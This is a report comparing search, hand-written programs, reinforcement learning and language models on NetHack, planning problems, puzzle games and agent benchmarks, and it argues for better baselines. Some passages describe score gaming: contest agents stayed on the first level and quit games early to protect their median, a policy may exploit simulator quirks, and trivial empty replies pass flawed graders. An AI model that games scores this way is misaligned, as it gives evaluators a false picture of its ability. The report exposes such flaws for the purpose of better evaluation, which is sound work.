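When a jackal appears while the hero is exploring a corridor, the program stops exploring and starts fighting. If the jackal nearly kills the hero, the program switches to healing, for example by drinking a potion or praying. Once the hero is safe, the program goes back to exploring with the map it already had. A strategy can contain other strategies. *AutoAscend*, the program's code repository, describes operations for repeating a strategy, running it until something happens, or letting another strategy take over.

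During a fight, the program chooses among 34 actions. The hero can move, hit, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth", a word that frightens off many monsters. A hand-written formula scores each action, and the program takes the highest-scoring one. The search is very shallow because it compares single actions instead of long sequences.

The program also has three rules about food. The hero eats fresh, safe corpses until full. If there are none and the hero is hungry, it eats rations it has collected. As a last resort, it prays when it begins to faint, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer. According to the team, these rules improved results significantly, especially for the weaker roles, although they involve almost no search.

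### What search adds and what the experts add

AutoAscend uses search to find routes across its maps and look for unexplored places. It also uses search to solve NetHack's version of Sokoban, a boulder-pushing puzzle, and to work out where a wand's ray might go after bouncing off walls.

But the search depends on hand-written knowledge of what is worth reaching and what is dangerous. For example, AutoAscend has a rule against hitting floating eyes at close range. These monsters never attack, but a hero who hits one with a sword may be killed by something else while paralysed. A pure search agent would have to die to learn this, and its graph would then record the danger only for one square of a dungeon that no longer exists.

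Expert knowledge also replaces experiments that would be slow or risky. AutoAscend can narrow down what an unknown item is from the price a shopkeeper asks for it. It takes its damage calculations from NetHack's code and a player-maintained wiki. If the hero has a long sword, the program is programmed to dip it in a fountain, which can turn it into the magic sword Excalibur. An agent without that knowledge would have little reason to try this even once, let alone repeatedly.

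Hambro and colleagues don't report how AutoAscend plays with its search but without its game knowledge, or the other way round, so it's hard to say exactly how much each contributes. Still, the contest is poor evidence for search in general. Every entrant could use the basic method of mapping a level and exploring it, and the top programs probably did better because they had thousands of lines of code about what to do along the way.

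### Searching with an undo button

Search becomes much more powerful in NetHack if it can return to an earlier state of the game. The game's random events come from a number generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes how a program called SWAGGINZZZ predicted these numbers in 2019 and won a game as a Tourist. The game's developers quickly closed that loophole.

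Ryan and colleagues work at Antithesis, a company that tests software by running it on a virtual machine that behaves identically every time. In November 2026, they announced that their system could find a way to win NetHack within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. When it succeeded, the median time was under two minutes. A person or an AI agent gives the system a partial description of how to play, and the system finds the rest by searching.

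This result also combines search with knowledge, so it doesn't show that search alone can beat NetHack. Because the machine is repeatable, the search can retry a fight after the hero dies. AutoAscend couldn't, since the challenge made agents play each dungeon once, so comparing the two success rates would be unfair to it. A winning sequence for one seed is useless in any other dungeon, which makes it similar to the Brute's recordings of Atari games.

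### What the score rewards

The contest score is NetHack's own, and it increases when the hero goes deeper, kills monsters or collects gold. It generally rises with good play, but it is a poor guide to how close an agent is to winning. A winning game can score as little as 12,200 points, while a sample of 20,000 winning games by human players averaged 6.98 million. AutoAscend's median of 5,300 is less than a thousandth of that average, and Hambro and colleagues describe it as just above a beginner's score.

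Its best games were much better. One in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000 points, and the same share reached the tenth dungeon level, though usually in different games. In a few games, the contest's agents scored over 100,000 points and went more than 20 levels down. Even then they were less than halfway down, and they would still have had to bring the Amulet back up.

Many entrants found that they could score more reliably by staying near the top of the dungeon and killing weak monsters. This protected the weaker characters but left them no chance of winning the game. Two of the four best neural entries seem to have deliberately kept the hero on the first level.

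The median also made long, successful games less valuable. An agent that scores 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 30,000 in five games has a median of 5,000, and would have the same median if it had quit the last game at 8,000. Some agents quit once they had enough points, which saved time for other games.

A hero who stays near the top of the dungeon instead of exploring runs out of food. Hunger was a problem even for AutoAscend, whose hero fainted at some point in 93% of games and was unconscious from hunger when the game ended in 32%. Some of the fainting happened because AutoAscend waits until the hero faints before praying.

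The score therefore shows that hand-written programs were better at surviving and collecting points. Both approaches were far from winning the game, and the score is weaker evidence of which was closer.

### Learning from the bot's own games

The difference between symbolic teams' knowledge of NetHack and neural teams' knowledge of machine learning doesn't fully explain the result. According to the organisers' report, the best symbolic teams often had extensive machine-learning experience. Both winning symbolic teams had meant to enter the neural track, but switched when they found that hand-written methods scaled much better.

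The organisers thought the neural agents struggled with several things that are easy to program by hand. A programmer can write "find Minetown" as a goal, save what the hero has seen in a variable, and copy a table of monster abilities from the wiki. A network trained from scratch has to discover all this from changes in the score, and may wait thousands of moves to find out whether a decision was good.

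Piterbarg and colleagues tried to get around that problem by training networks to copy AutoAscend. They extended the bot's code to record which strategy was running at each move, then generated a large set of games, so that a network could learn from the bot's choice of strategy as well as its keystrokes. They also tested better network designs and added reinforcement learning after the copying stage.

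Their best agent's median score was 127% higher than that of earlier fully neural agents when it learned only from recorded games, and 25% higher when it could also learn by playing. It still scored far below AutoAscend, and they found that scaling up alone would not close the gap.

This is better evidence of a weakness in the networks than the contest was, because they no longer had to discover good play. But a program's moves don't include all the information used to choose them. AutoAscend might identify an unknown potion from its shop price and drink it 2,000 moves later. Unless the network's memory still holds the price, it lacks the information that explains the move. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate a failure to learn from a failure to remember.

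### Language models with and without hand-written skills

A language model should have an advantage over a network trained from scratch, since its training data probably includes much of what players have written about NetHack. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, includes NetHack alongside several easier environments. The model receives a text description of the situation and picks an action.

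BALROG replaces the in-game score with a progression measure from 0 to 100. According to Epoch AI's methods summary, *BALROG*, the measure depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the hero reaches. An agent therefore can't score high just by collecting gold near the entrance, though it can still raise its score by gaining experience there.

In September 2026, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues used this measure in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* to test how much hand-written skills help language models. They wrote 78 skills for NetHack, such as exploring a level, fighting at close range or escaping in an emergency. Each skill is a short program that may carry out many moves. They tested 14 models, which chose single moves, skills or both. All three versions kept the same maps and inventory records.

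| Average over 14 models | Single moves | Mixed | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| In-game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

The skills nearly tripled progression and made games much cheaper to run, because the model made fewer decisions. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with the skills, compared with 3% when it chose single moves.

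This directly measures what hand-written expertise can add, since the model stays the same. The expertise clearly helped, but it did not make these models good players. Their average score with skills was 318, while AutoAscend's median was 5,300. The two tests used different characters and limits, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of almost 17 times. AutoAscend has different skills and hand-written rules for when to use each one. The language models may have been weakest at deciding when to use each skill.

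Skills also made learning faster. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning, and the average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large with skills as with single moves. The number of training updates was the same in both cases, but one skill can carry out many moves, so the models with skills could train on much more of the game. That may explain part of their advantage.

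### GPT-6 Astra's win

The 14 models did not include the strongest ones of late 2026. On September 21, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a 37,140-turn game of NetHack on a public server, on its third attempt. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this was the first win by a language-model agent.

In January, Kenny thought a language model would need a carefully hand-built harness to win. But Astra built its own, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness gave Astra the game screen with some added structure, let it send several moves at once, used helper programs for tedious jobs, and stored notes in files. Astra could also consult NetHack's source code.

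Astra still relied heavily on human knowledge of the game, through the source code and whatever it had learned about NetHack in training, but no programmer had to turn that knowledge into rules. The 2021 result therefore seems to reflect a weakness in the learning methods of the time, which had no good way to acquire and use what people already knew, rather than a lasting limit on learned agents.

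Astra won one of only three attempts, and it played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. It's also unclear how much of its success came from the helper programs, which may have included the kind of route-finding that AutoAscend does. Running Astra without them, or giving them to a weaker model, would help show how much they contributed.

Whether AutoAscend still leads depends on the measure. Astra is ahead on wins, which the challenge counted first, because AutoAscend won none of its games in the final test. AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 across all roles still appears to be the best under the challenge's conditions, perhaps partly because a large language model would struggle to finish a game every 21 seconds. It's less clear which would lead on BALROG's progression measure, since Cupiał and colleagues' comparison covers only language models.

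## Puzzle games and planning problems: search that is given the rules

In a classical planning problem, the solver starts with a complete description of the situation and the rules, and every action has a predictable result. It can therefore work out the whole solution before making a move. This isn't possible in NetHack, where an attack may miss and the player doesn't know what is behind the next door. Search programs have been good at classical planning for decades, while most language models still failed at very small planning problems in 2024. By 2026, one language model solved slightly more problems than the best planning programs in the same test.

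### A planning problem with three blocks

Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, C is on top of A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C:

```
(:init (on C A) (on-table A) (on-table B)
       (clear B) (clear C) (hand-empty))
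(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

Each item in the first list is a fact, and any fact not on the list is false. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The hand has four actions: it can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another block, or unstack one. Every action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. This is the action for stacking block x on block y:

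```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

A plan is a sequence of actions that makes all the goal facts true. The shortest plan here has six actions: unstack C, put it down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B.

Three blocks have only 22 states, so breadth-first search finds this plan immediately. Five blocks have 866 states and ten have about 105 million, so larger problems need a search that estimates which states are promising.

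### How LAMA finds a plan

*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a program that won its category at the 2008 International Planning Competition. The program reads the rules from the PDDL file, so the same program can stack blocks or plan deliveries.

LAMA first runs a greedy search, which always continues from the state that seems closest to the goal according to heuristics, or quick estimates of how much work is left. One heuristic solves an easier version of the problem, in which actions can make facts true but never false. The hand still counts as empty after picking up a block, so it never has to put one down. From the starting position above, the easier problem takes five actions, one fewer than the real one.

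Such estimates can be misleading. The hand can start by unstacking C or picking up B. The estimate is 5 after unstacking C and 4 after picking up B, so a search that used only this heuristic would pick up B first and then stack it on C, which is still on top of A. The only move from there leads back to a state the search has already seen, so it would return to the start and unstack C. The bad estimate wastes a little time, but the search still finds a plan.

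LAMA's other heuristic counts landmarks, facts that must become true at some point in every plan. In the example, A has to be clear before the hand can pick it up, and the hand has to hold A and B at separate points. LAMA also works out a sensible order for landmarks. B should go on C before A goes on B, because otherwise the hand would have to take A off again to move B.

LAMA keeps a separate queue of states for each heuristic and alternates between them. It has additional queues for states reached by actions that the heuristics recommend, and uses these more often when the search is making progress. LAMA only changes the order in which it examines states, whereas IW(1) discards most of them.

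Once it has a plan, LAMA starts again and looks for a cheaper one. It now picks the state with the lowest value of

```
w × estimated cost still to come + cost so far
```

With a high *w*, the search strongly favours states that it estimates are close to the goal. LAMA lowers *w* from one search to the next, which makes the search slower but the plans better, and continues until it runs out of time or has no states left to search.

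### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on problems like these. Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The model reads the rules and the starting position, usually in plain English, and writes a plan, which a program checks.

The benchmark also has versions with different names for the same things. In one, "pickup" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast", according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). Another uses random strings. A planner treats all these versions as the same problem because it uses only the rules, not the meanings of the words.

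Language models did far worse with the new names. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each solver got right without seeing a worked example. The results for the later models come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). Fast Downward is the planning system that LAMA is built on.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
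| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 | 600 |

None of these problems has more than 866 states, so the planner's perfect score is not impressive in itself. The small size also makes the models' failures more serious, because the problems need so little search.

The renaming suggests that the earlier models relied heavily on familiar words. Even when Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a translation back into the ordinary names, it solved only 10% of the problems. This makes it less likely that the model failed only because "feast" is a confusing name for lifting a block, one that people might struggle with too.

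The first reasoning models were much better but still unreliable on longer plans. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks and ordinary names. On the small problems, it averaged about 40 seconds each, compared with 0.12 seconds for Fast Downward.

The more recent *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) changed the names gradually, testing Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems each time. The model solved 67.5% with ordinary names, 47.5% when half the names were meaningless, and 40% when all of them were. The shortest plans stayed the same length, so the problems were no harder to search. With only 40 problems the exact percentages are uncertain, but the decline agrees with the earlier results.

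### A language model draws level with the planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They created 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models could not have seen the solutions in training. The domains include Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, an elevator-scheduling domain with up to 470 passengers, and the box-pushing game Sokoban.

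The models received the PDDL files and worked examples from two other domains. They had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so they couldn't write a search program or call a planner. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. A program called VAL checked the models' plans.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears in a 2026 revision of the paper, solved 245 problems. The planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar 227 and LAMA 204. OpenAI's GPT-5 did about as well as the planners, and GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems.

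With disguised names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems, only 6% fewer than with the original names. On the much easier PlanBench problems, o1-preview lost almost half its score with misleading names and more than half with random ones. Familiar words still help Gemini, but they don't explain most of its success.

Gemini leads by only 11 problems, so another run might reverse the order. The close scores are still remarkable because the model has to write out every action correctly, and some plans are very long. LAMA's longest plan in the elevator domain has 1,438 actions.

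Both sides get the same rules, which makes this comparison fairer than most in this report, but Gemini ran on Google's hardware without the planners' time and memory limits. The result shows that a learned model can now solve these problems without a search program, but not that it does so with as little computation as the planners.

Planners also have weaknesses that more time may not fix. In the Spanner domain, an agent collects spanners on the way to a gate and uses them to tighten nuts there. In the usual version, each spanner works only once and the agent can't go back for more, so a person who read the rules would pick up every spanner along the way. LAMA guides its search with a simplified version of the problem that ignores both restrictions. One spanner then seems enough for any number of nuts, and the search gets little guidance to collect more. The problems had up to 474 spanners,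 but LAMA's longest plan had only 21 actions, so it probably solved only the small ones.

### PuzzleJAX: one set of games, three kinds of player

*PuzzleJAX* (2025) compares search, reinforcement learning and language models on puzzle games. It is a fast remake of PuzzleScript, a free tool that Stephen Lavelle released in 2013 and that people have used to make thousands of small games. A PuzzleScript rule describes a pattern on the board and what it turns into. This one is the main rule of Sokoban:

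```
[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]
```

It means that if the player moves towards a crate in the next cell, the crate moves the same way. The remake can run hundreds of existing games, and the main tests use about a dozen of them.

The three kinds of player work under very different conditions:

| | Breadth-first search | Reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
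| What it gets | A working copy of the game | The board, and a reward for getting closer to the goal | The board as text, the rules and the list of actions |
| Limit per level | 1 million steps or one minute | 5 million training steps | 100 moves per attempt |
| Can return to an earlier state | Yes, to any | Only by restarting | No |

In the first published results, breadth-first search solved 59 of 72 levels and completed eight of the twelve games. The revised paper has it completing half the games. These are some of the first results, with the average length of human solutions from a small later playtest:

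| Game | Levels solved by search | Most steps used on a level | Average human solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban Basic | 2 of 2 | 900 | 32 moves |
| Travelling Salesman | 11 of 11 | 2,204 | 14 moves |
| Blocks | 1 of 1 | 788,146 | 74 moves |
| Lime Rick | 4 of 10 | 1,000,000 | 58 moves |
| Zen Puzzle Garden | 0 of 5 | 1,000,000 | 65 moves |
| Notsnake | 0 of 1 | 42,000 | 95 moves |

Whether the search succeeds depends more on the number of different states than on the length of the solution. The search solved Blocks, which is mostly a maze, even though people needed 74 moves. In Notsnake, the player has to colour the whole board, and stepping on a coloured tile changes it back, so the number of possible boards doubles with each extra tile, much as in ft09.

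In Travelling Salesman, the player must also visit every place, but can't visit any place twice. Wrong choices soon lead to dead ends, so the number of states stays small. Zen Puzzle Garden has a similar rule for its patch of sand, but the player can walk freely around the edge and enter from many sides, which probably leaves too many routes to try.

The search on Notsnake failed after 42,000 steps, and the revised paper describes a search of a million steps that also failed, so running out of time may not explain the first failure.

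Reinforcement learning had almost the opposite strengths. A separate network for each level learned to solve games with short solutions, such as Slidings, in which the player slides boulders onto targets. In Sokoban, the network's reward rose whenever crates got closer to their targets, so it tended to push them into positions that made the level unsolvable. Breadth-first search does not use this reward and needed at most 900 steps. But in Notsnake, the network got closer to a full solution than the search did. *PuzzleJAX* points out that this comparison may be unfair to the search, which had fewer steps.

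The language models did well only in Slidings, where OpenAI's o3-mini won every attempt and DeepSeek-R1 won 91%. In Sokoban Basic, o3-mini won half its attempts. In Take Heart Lass, a race against spreading black tiles, DeepSeek-R1 won 25% and o3-mini 23%, while search solved 11 of the 12 levels. None of the models made much progress in Blocks, Notsnake or Zen Puzzle Garden.

These models are from around the start of 2025, well before language models improved so much on ARC-AGI-3. They also had no memory of earlier moves. People needed 95 moves on average in Notsnake, so a model with a limit of 100 had almost no room for mistakes.

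### Working code against a description

Both the search and the language models had the complete rules in *PuzzleJAX*, so the models can't have lost because they failed to discover the rules. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, an agent that loses may never have found out how the game works.

But the search had the rules as working code. It could test a move by running it, and a mistake used up only one of its million steps. A language model had to work out the result in its reasoning, then commit to a real move that it couldn't take back. If breadth-first search had to try every step as a real move under the language model's limit, it would fail on at least one level of Sokoban Basic, where it needed 900 steps.

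The comparison shows that some levels need very little computation once a player can simulate the game, and that these models couldn't do that computation reliably from a written description. It doesn't show which method is better at solving puzzles in general. Letting the same models save and restore game states and try moves in the simulator would test how much the simulator contributes. An even better test would let them write their own simulator from the rules, as the strongest ARC-AGI-3 agents did from observation.

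### The planner as a reference

If the aim is to test what a model can do by itself, a planner is most useful as a reference. It can show that a problem has a solution. Breadth-first search can find the shortest solution and, on small problems, prove that none exists by examining every reachable state. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems. It recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

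Planning heuristics can also estimate difficulty without solving the problem. Debnath and colleagues tested one that, like LAMA's, ignores the facts that actions make false. It estimates how many actions each goal needs separately, then adds the estimates. In the three-block example, that is 2 for putting B on C and 3 for putting A on B, or 5 in total. Across three domains, its ranking of problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan. A neural network built for the same purpose reached 0.40. The test left out problems too large for breadth-first search, so the heuristic may be less accurate on harder ones.

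This measures difficulty for a planner, which isn't always difficulty for a language model. Qwen's results fell when the names changed, although the heuristic would give the same estimates. According to *PuzzleJAX*, Lavelle worried that adding a search-based solver to PuzzleScript's editor might encourage designers to make levels that are hard for search but no fun for people to play.

### The planner as a tool

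Someone who just needs a plan has little reason to forbid the model from using a planner. Valmeekam and colleagues calculated that o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o, while Fast Downward ran on a personal computer for practically nothing. They suggested that a cheaper model could translate a problem into PDDL and leave the search to a planner. Where that isn't practical, a model can propose plans and a checking program can reject the bad ones. A system of this kind had already solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems.

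If a problem already comes in PDDL, passing it to a planner takes almost no skill, and the score mostly measures the planner. Debnath and colleagues compared ways of dividing problems between Qwen and a planner. The planner alone solved every problem, because they had chosen problems that search could solve. Sending the problems with fewer objects to Qwen instead lowered the success rate to 64% in Blocksworld and 32% in a delivery domain.

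Pairing a model with a planner makes a more interesting test when the model has to write the rules itself. Suppose the model translates an English description of Blocksworld but omits the rule that stacking a block makes the one below it no longer clear. The planner may then stack B on C and lift C with B still on top. This plan follows the model's rules but fails with real blocks at the third action. Because the planner does the search, the test would measure how well the model understands the problem.

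The model and the planner can also work on the same problem independently, because checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A system that ran both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu on the 360 competition-style problems, and kept any plan VAL accepted, would solve at least 245. It would solve more if the planner solved any problems the model missed.

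## How to choose and report a baseline

The planners in the last comparison are strong baselines that researchers have improved for decades. A much weaker program can also be a good baseline, because a high score from it can show that a test doesn't require the ability it is supposed to measure. The table lists six kinds of baseline, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What it does | What a high score suggests |
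|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Stops at once or returns an empty answer | The grader rewards inaction |
| Random agent | Picks any allowed action | Luck can finish some tasks |
| Random among effective actions | Avoids actions that change nothing | The hard part is finding the controls |
| Systematic search | Records its actions and goes back to untried ones | Persistence and a good record are enough |
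| Repeated model call | Asks a language model again when its answer fails a check | Complicated agents built on that model may add little |
| Expert program | Follows hand-written rules for this task | A programmer can write down what the task requires |

Comparing neighbouring rows helps to show what makes a game difficult. In the 4,000-action runs on the ARC-AGI-3 preview, random clicking on patches did as well as the full graph search on ft09 and vc33, so the main obstacle in those games was finding the buttons, but on as66 adding the graph improved the result.

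### Agents that do nothing

τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customer-service requests under a company's rules. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database of bookings or orders. Sometimes the right response is to refuse, for example when a customer wants to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The grader then checks that the database is still the same, so an agent that stops immediately passes.

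Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had solved 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than the do-nothing agent. Another trivial agent, which copies the whole database into its reply so that the reply contains any text the grader looks for, passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later ran an empty attempt through the official scorer and found that it passed 5 of 115 retail tasks (4.3%), slightly below the earlier 6%.

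This makes other scores on the airline tasks hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 language models on 50 of these tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but at least seven scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30%.

Those seven models may still be at least as useful as an agent that does nothing. A model that scores 30% has passed 15 of the 50 tasks. If 19 of the tasks require no action, it may have passed only tasks from that group, or it may have passed about half of the other 31 and wrongly changed the database whenever it should have refused. Separate scores for the two groups would show which.

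Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has revised it several times. *τ²-Bench* (2025) split the grading into separate checks, including checks of the final database, what the agent told the customer and which actions it took. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release also uses a language model to judge the agent's behaviour on 112 retail tasks, although only 40 of them contain anything for it to judge. The airline tasks are still graded on the database and any required text. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts substantive changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. A do-nothing agent can probably still pass some of the airline tasks, and running it on the new release would settle the question at almost no cost.

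The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 tasks, excluding those with wrong answer keys or unclear instructions. However, a task with a correct answer key and clear instructions can still reward an empty reply if the correct response is to refuse.

WebArena, a test on copies of real websites, had a similar fault. Its language-model judge accepted an empty answer for tasks labelled "N/A". *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a revised version, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and answers, and graders that always give the same result for the same attempt.

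At least eight of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined had reported no score for a trivial agent. Some newer benchmarks include one. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on tasks across several online services, reports that a do-nothing agent passes none of its 397 validation tasks.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) sets a rule that a metric can't be a headline result unless a real agent beats an empty answer on it. The rule came from experience with agents that move database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL. One metric compared the output of the old and new code and counted two empty outputs as a perfect match. Of the first 20 pieces of code, 11 produced no output on Oracle, so an empty answer scored very well. It outscored the real agent on every headline metric the project had published until then.

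### Random actions and fixed routines

A random agent can also expose weak scoring. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through interactive psychology experiments, ran a random agent ten times on each of ten tasks. The agent pressed a random valid key on every trial and still got an average composite score of 31.31, partly because it always finished the experiment. In an earlier run, random play had passed four of the behavioural measures too easily, so *CogArena* tightened two of them, replaced one and dropped one.

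A benchmark on which idle and random agents fail can still have a simple solution. ALFWorld is a set of text games about household tasks, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that searches cabinets, drawers and other places in a fixed order until it finds the object, then carries out a fixed sequence of steps for that type of task. The script solved all 134 games in the test set of unseen rooms, while the best trained language-model agent they tested solved 91.8%.

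The script's search order comes from counting where objects usually are in the training games, so it isn't quite training-free. But counting involves very little learning, and with these counts the script averaged only 9.7 steps per game.

Chen and Chen also tested the trained agents with every observation blank, and the best one still solved 74.6% of the games. At every step, the software gives the agent a list of possible actions, which reveals where some objects are. For example, "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on the list only if the bowl is there.

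The script's perfect score on ordinary ALFWorld doesn't mean it is the better agent in general, because that score doesn't measure how well an agent handles failed actions. When 30% of its attempts to handle objects silently failed, the script solved only 33.6% of the games, while the trained agent solved 87.3%. Adding one rule, to repeat any action that gets the reply "Nothing happens", brought the script back to 100%.

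### A search engine and a second try

WebVoyager tests agents on 15 live websites, and some developers had reported success rates close to 90%. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built an agent that only writes a Google query, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks, so about half of the benchmark seems to require no real navigation.

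Xue and colleagues responded with a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. The simple agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample, including about half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones. OpenAI's Operator solved 61% of the full set. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers told Operator and the other full agents not to use Google Search, the only tool the simple agent had. The 22% is more useful for judging the tasks than the agents. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) later tried to make testing on the original benchmark more consistent.

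For agents built around a language model, the most important simple baseline is often the same model with a few more tries. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with a few example tests. They compared published agents with three simple methods:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times and stops when its code passes the example tests.
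- Warming does the same but raises the model's temperature, which makes its answers more varied.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones if the tests fail.

The table gives averages over five runs. The published agents are Reflexion, which has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again; LDB, which has the model debug its code step by step; and LATS, which searches a tree of possible solutions.

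| Agent | Problems solved | Cost for all 164 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB and warming did equally well, but LDB cost more than twice as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether reflection and debugging help with writing code, though they may be useful on problems harder than those in HumanEval.

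Retrying also depends on having a way to check an answer. HumanEval supplies tests that the agent can run without penalty, but a customer-service agent that has cancelled the wrong booking can't simply try again.

One response to the call for cost figures is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's web page *TAU-bench Airline*, which plots each agent's accuracy against its cost and marks the best trade-offs.

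### Access and budgets

The baseline and the learned agent should have the same information, or the report should list the differences. Even a list of possible actions, which may look like a mere convenience, can reveal most of the answer, as in ALFWorld. Simulator access needs particular care because it can raise scores so much, as it did for Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge.

The harness is also part of an agent's access, and its settings had a large effect on ARC-AGI-3 results. Small differences in error handling can matter too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* notes that τ-bench comes with four harnesses. One of them ends the attempt if the model writes a badly formed command, while another tolerates the same mistake.

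A budget can limit actions, time, computation or money, and each limit favours different agents. A search program can make thousands of moves while a language model chooses one, so a time limit favours search and an action limit usually favours the model. For a trained agent, the budget should include training, which determined which agent won in some of the robot navigation tests. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the number of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) as well as the cost in dollars, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

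### Tuning and the missing simple method

Researchers spend more time improving their own method than improving the baseline. The classical navigation pipeline that lost to the trained agents in Habitat, for example, was still using settings for another simulator. Researchers should therefore report how many settings they tried for each method, on which tasks, and whether the baseline ran with its original settings.

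Sometimes nobody has seriously tried a simple method at all. In the 2010s, researchers often tested reinforcement learning on simulated walking robots in a physics program called MuJoCo, usually with neural networks. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, replaced the network with a linear policy, in which each motor command is just a weighted sum of the sensor readings. They trained the weights as follows:

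1. Choose a small random change to all the weights.
2. Run the robot once with the change added and once with it subtracted.
3. Repeat this for a number of random changes.
4. Move the weights towards the changes that earned more reward, in proportion to the difference.

Suppose a policy has one weight, now at 2.0. If the robot earns 50 points with the weight at 2.1 and 40 with it at 1.9, the method raises the weight. For all the weights together, the update is

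```
new weights = old weights
            + step size × average of [(reward with change added

− reward with change subtracted) × change]
```

The full method also puts the sensor readings on a common scale, adjusts the step size to how much the rewards vary, and ignores the least promising changes.

The search method needed no more simulated experience than the best published methods, and it used at most a fifteenth of the computation of the fastest competitor. On the humanoid robot task, which researchers considered one of the hardest, it found policies with an average reward above 11,500, the highest anyone had reported.

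This method is a form of training rather than training-free search because it searches over a policy's weights and fits them to the rewards, so the resulting robot controller is a learned agent. Its success contradicted the assumption that these tasks required a neural network and a complicated training method. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht went further and suggested that the tasks rewarded exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk.

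### Built-in knowledge and new tasks

Hand-written rules can make an agent look more general than it is. Kapoor and colleagues examined STeP, which then led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. STeP uses a language model but also has fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For example, it finds a user's page on the copy of Reddit by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its addresses. This rule was reasonable for STeP's developers, who wanted an agent for tasks they knew in advance, but the score is a poor guide to how the agent would do on an unfamiliar website.

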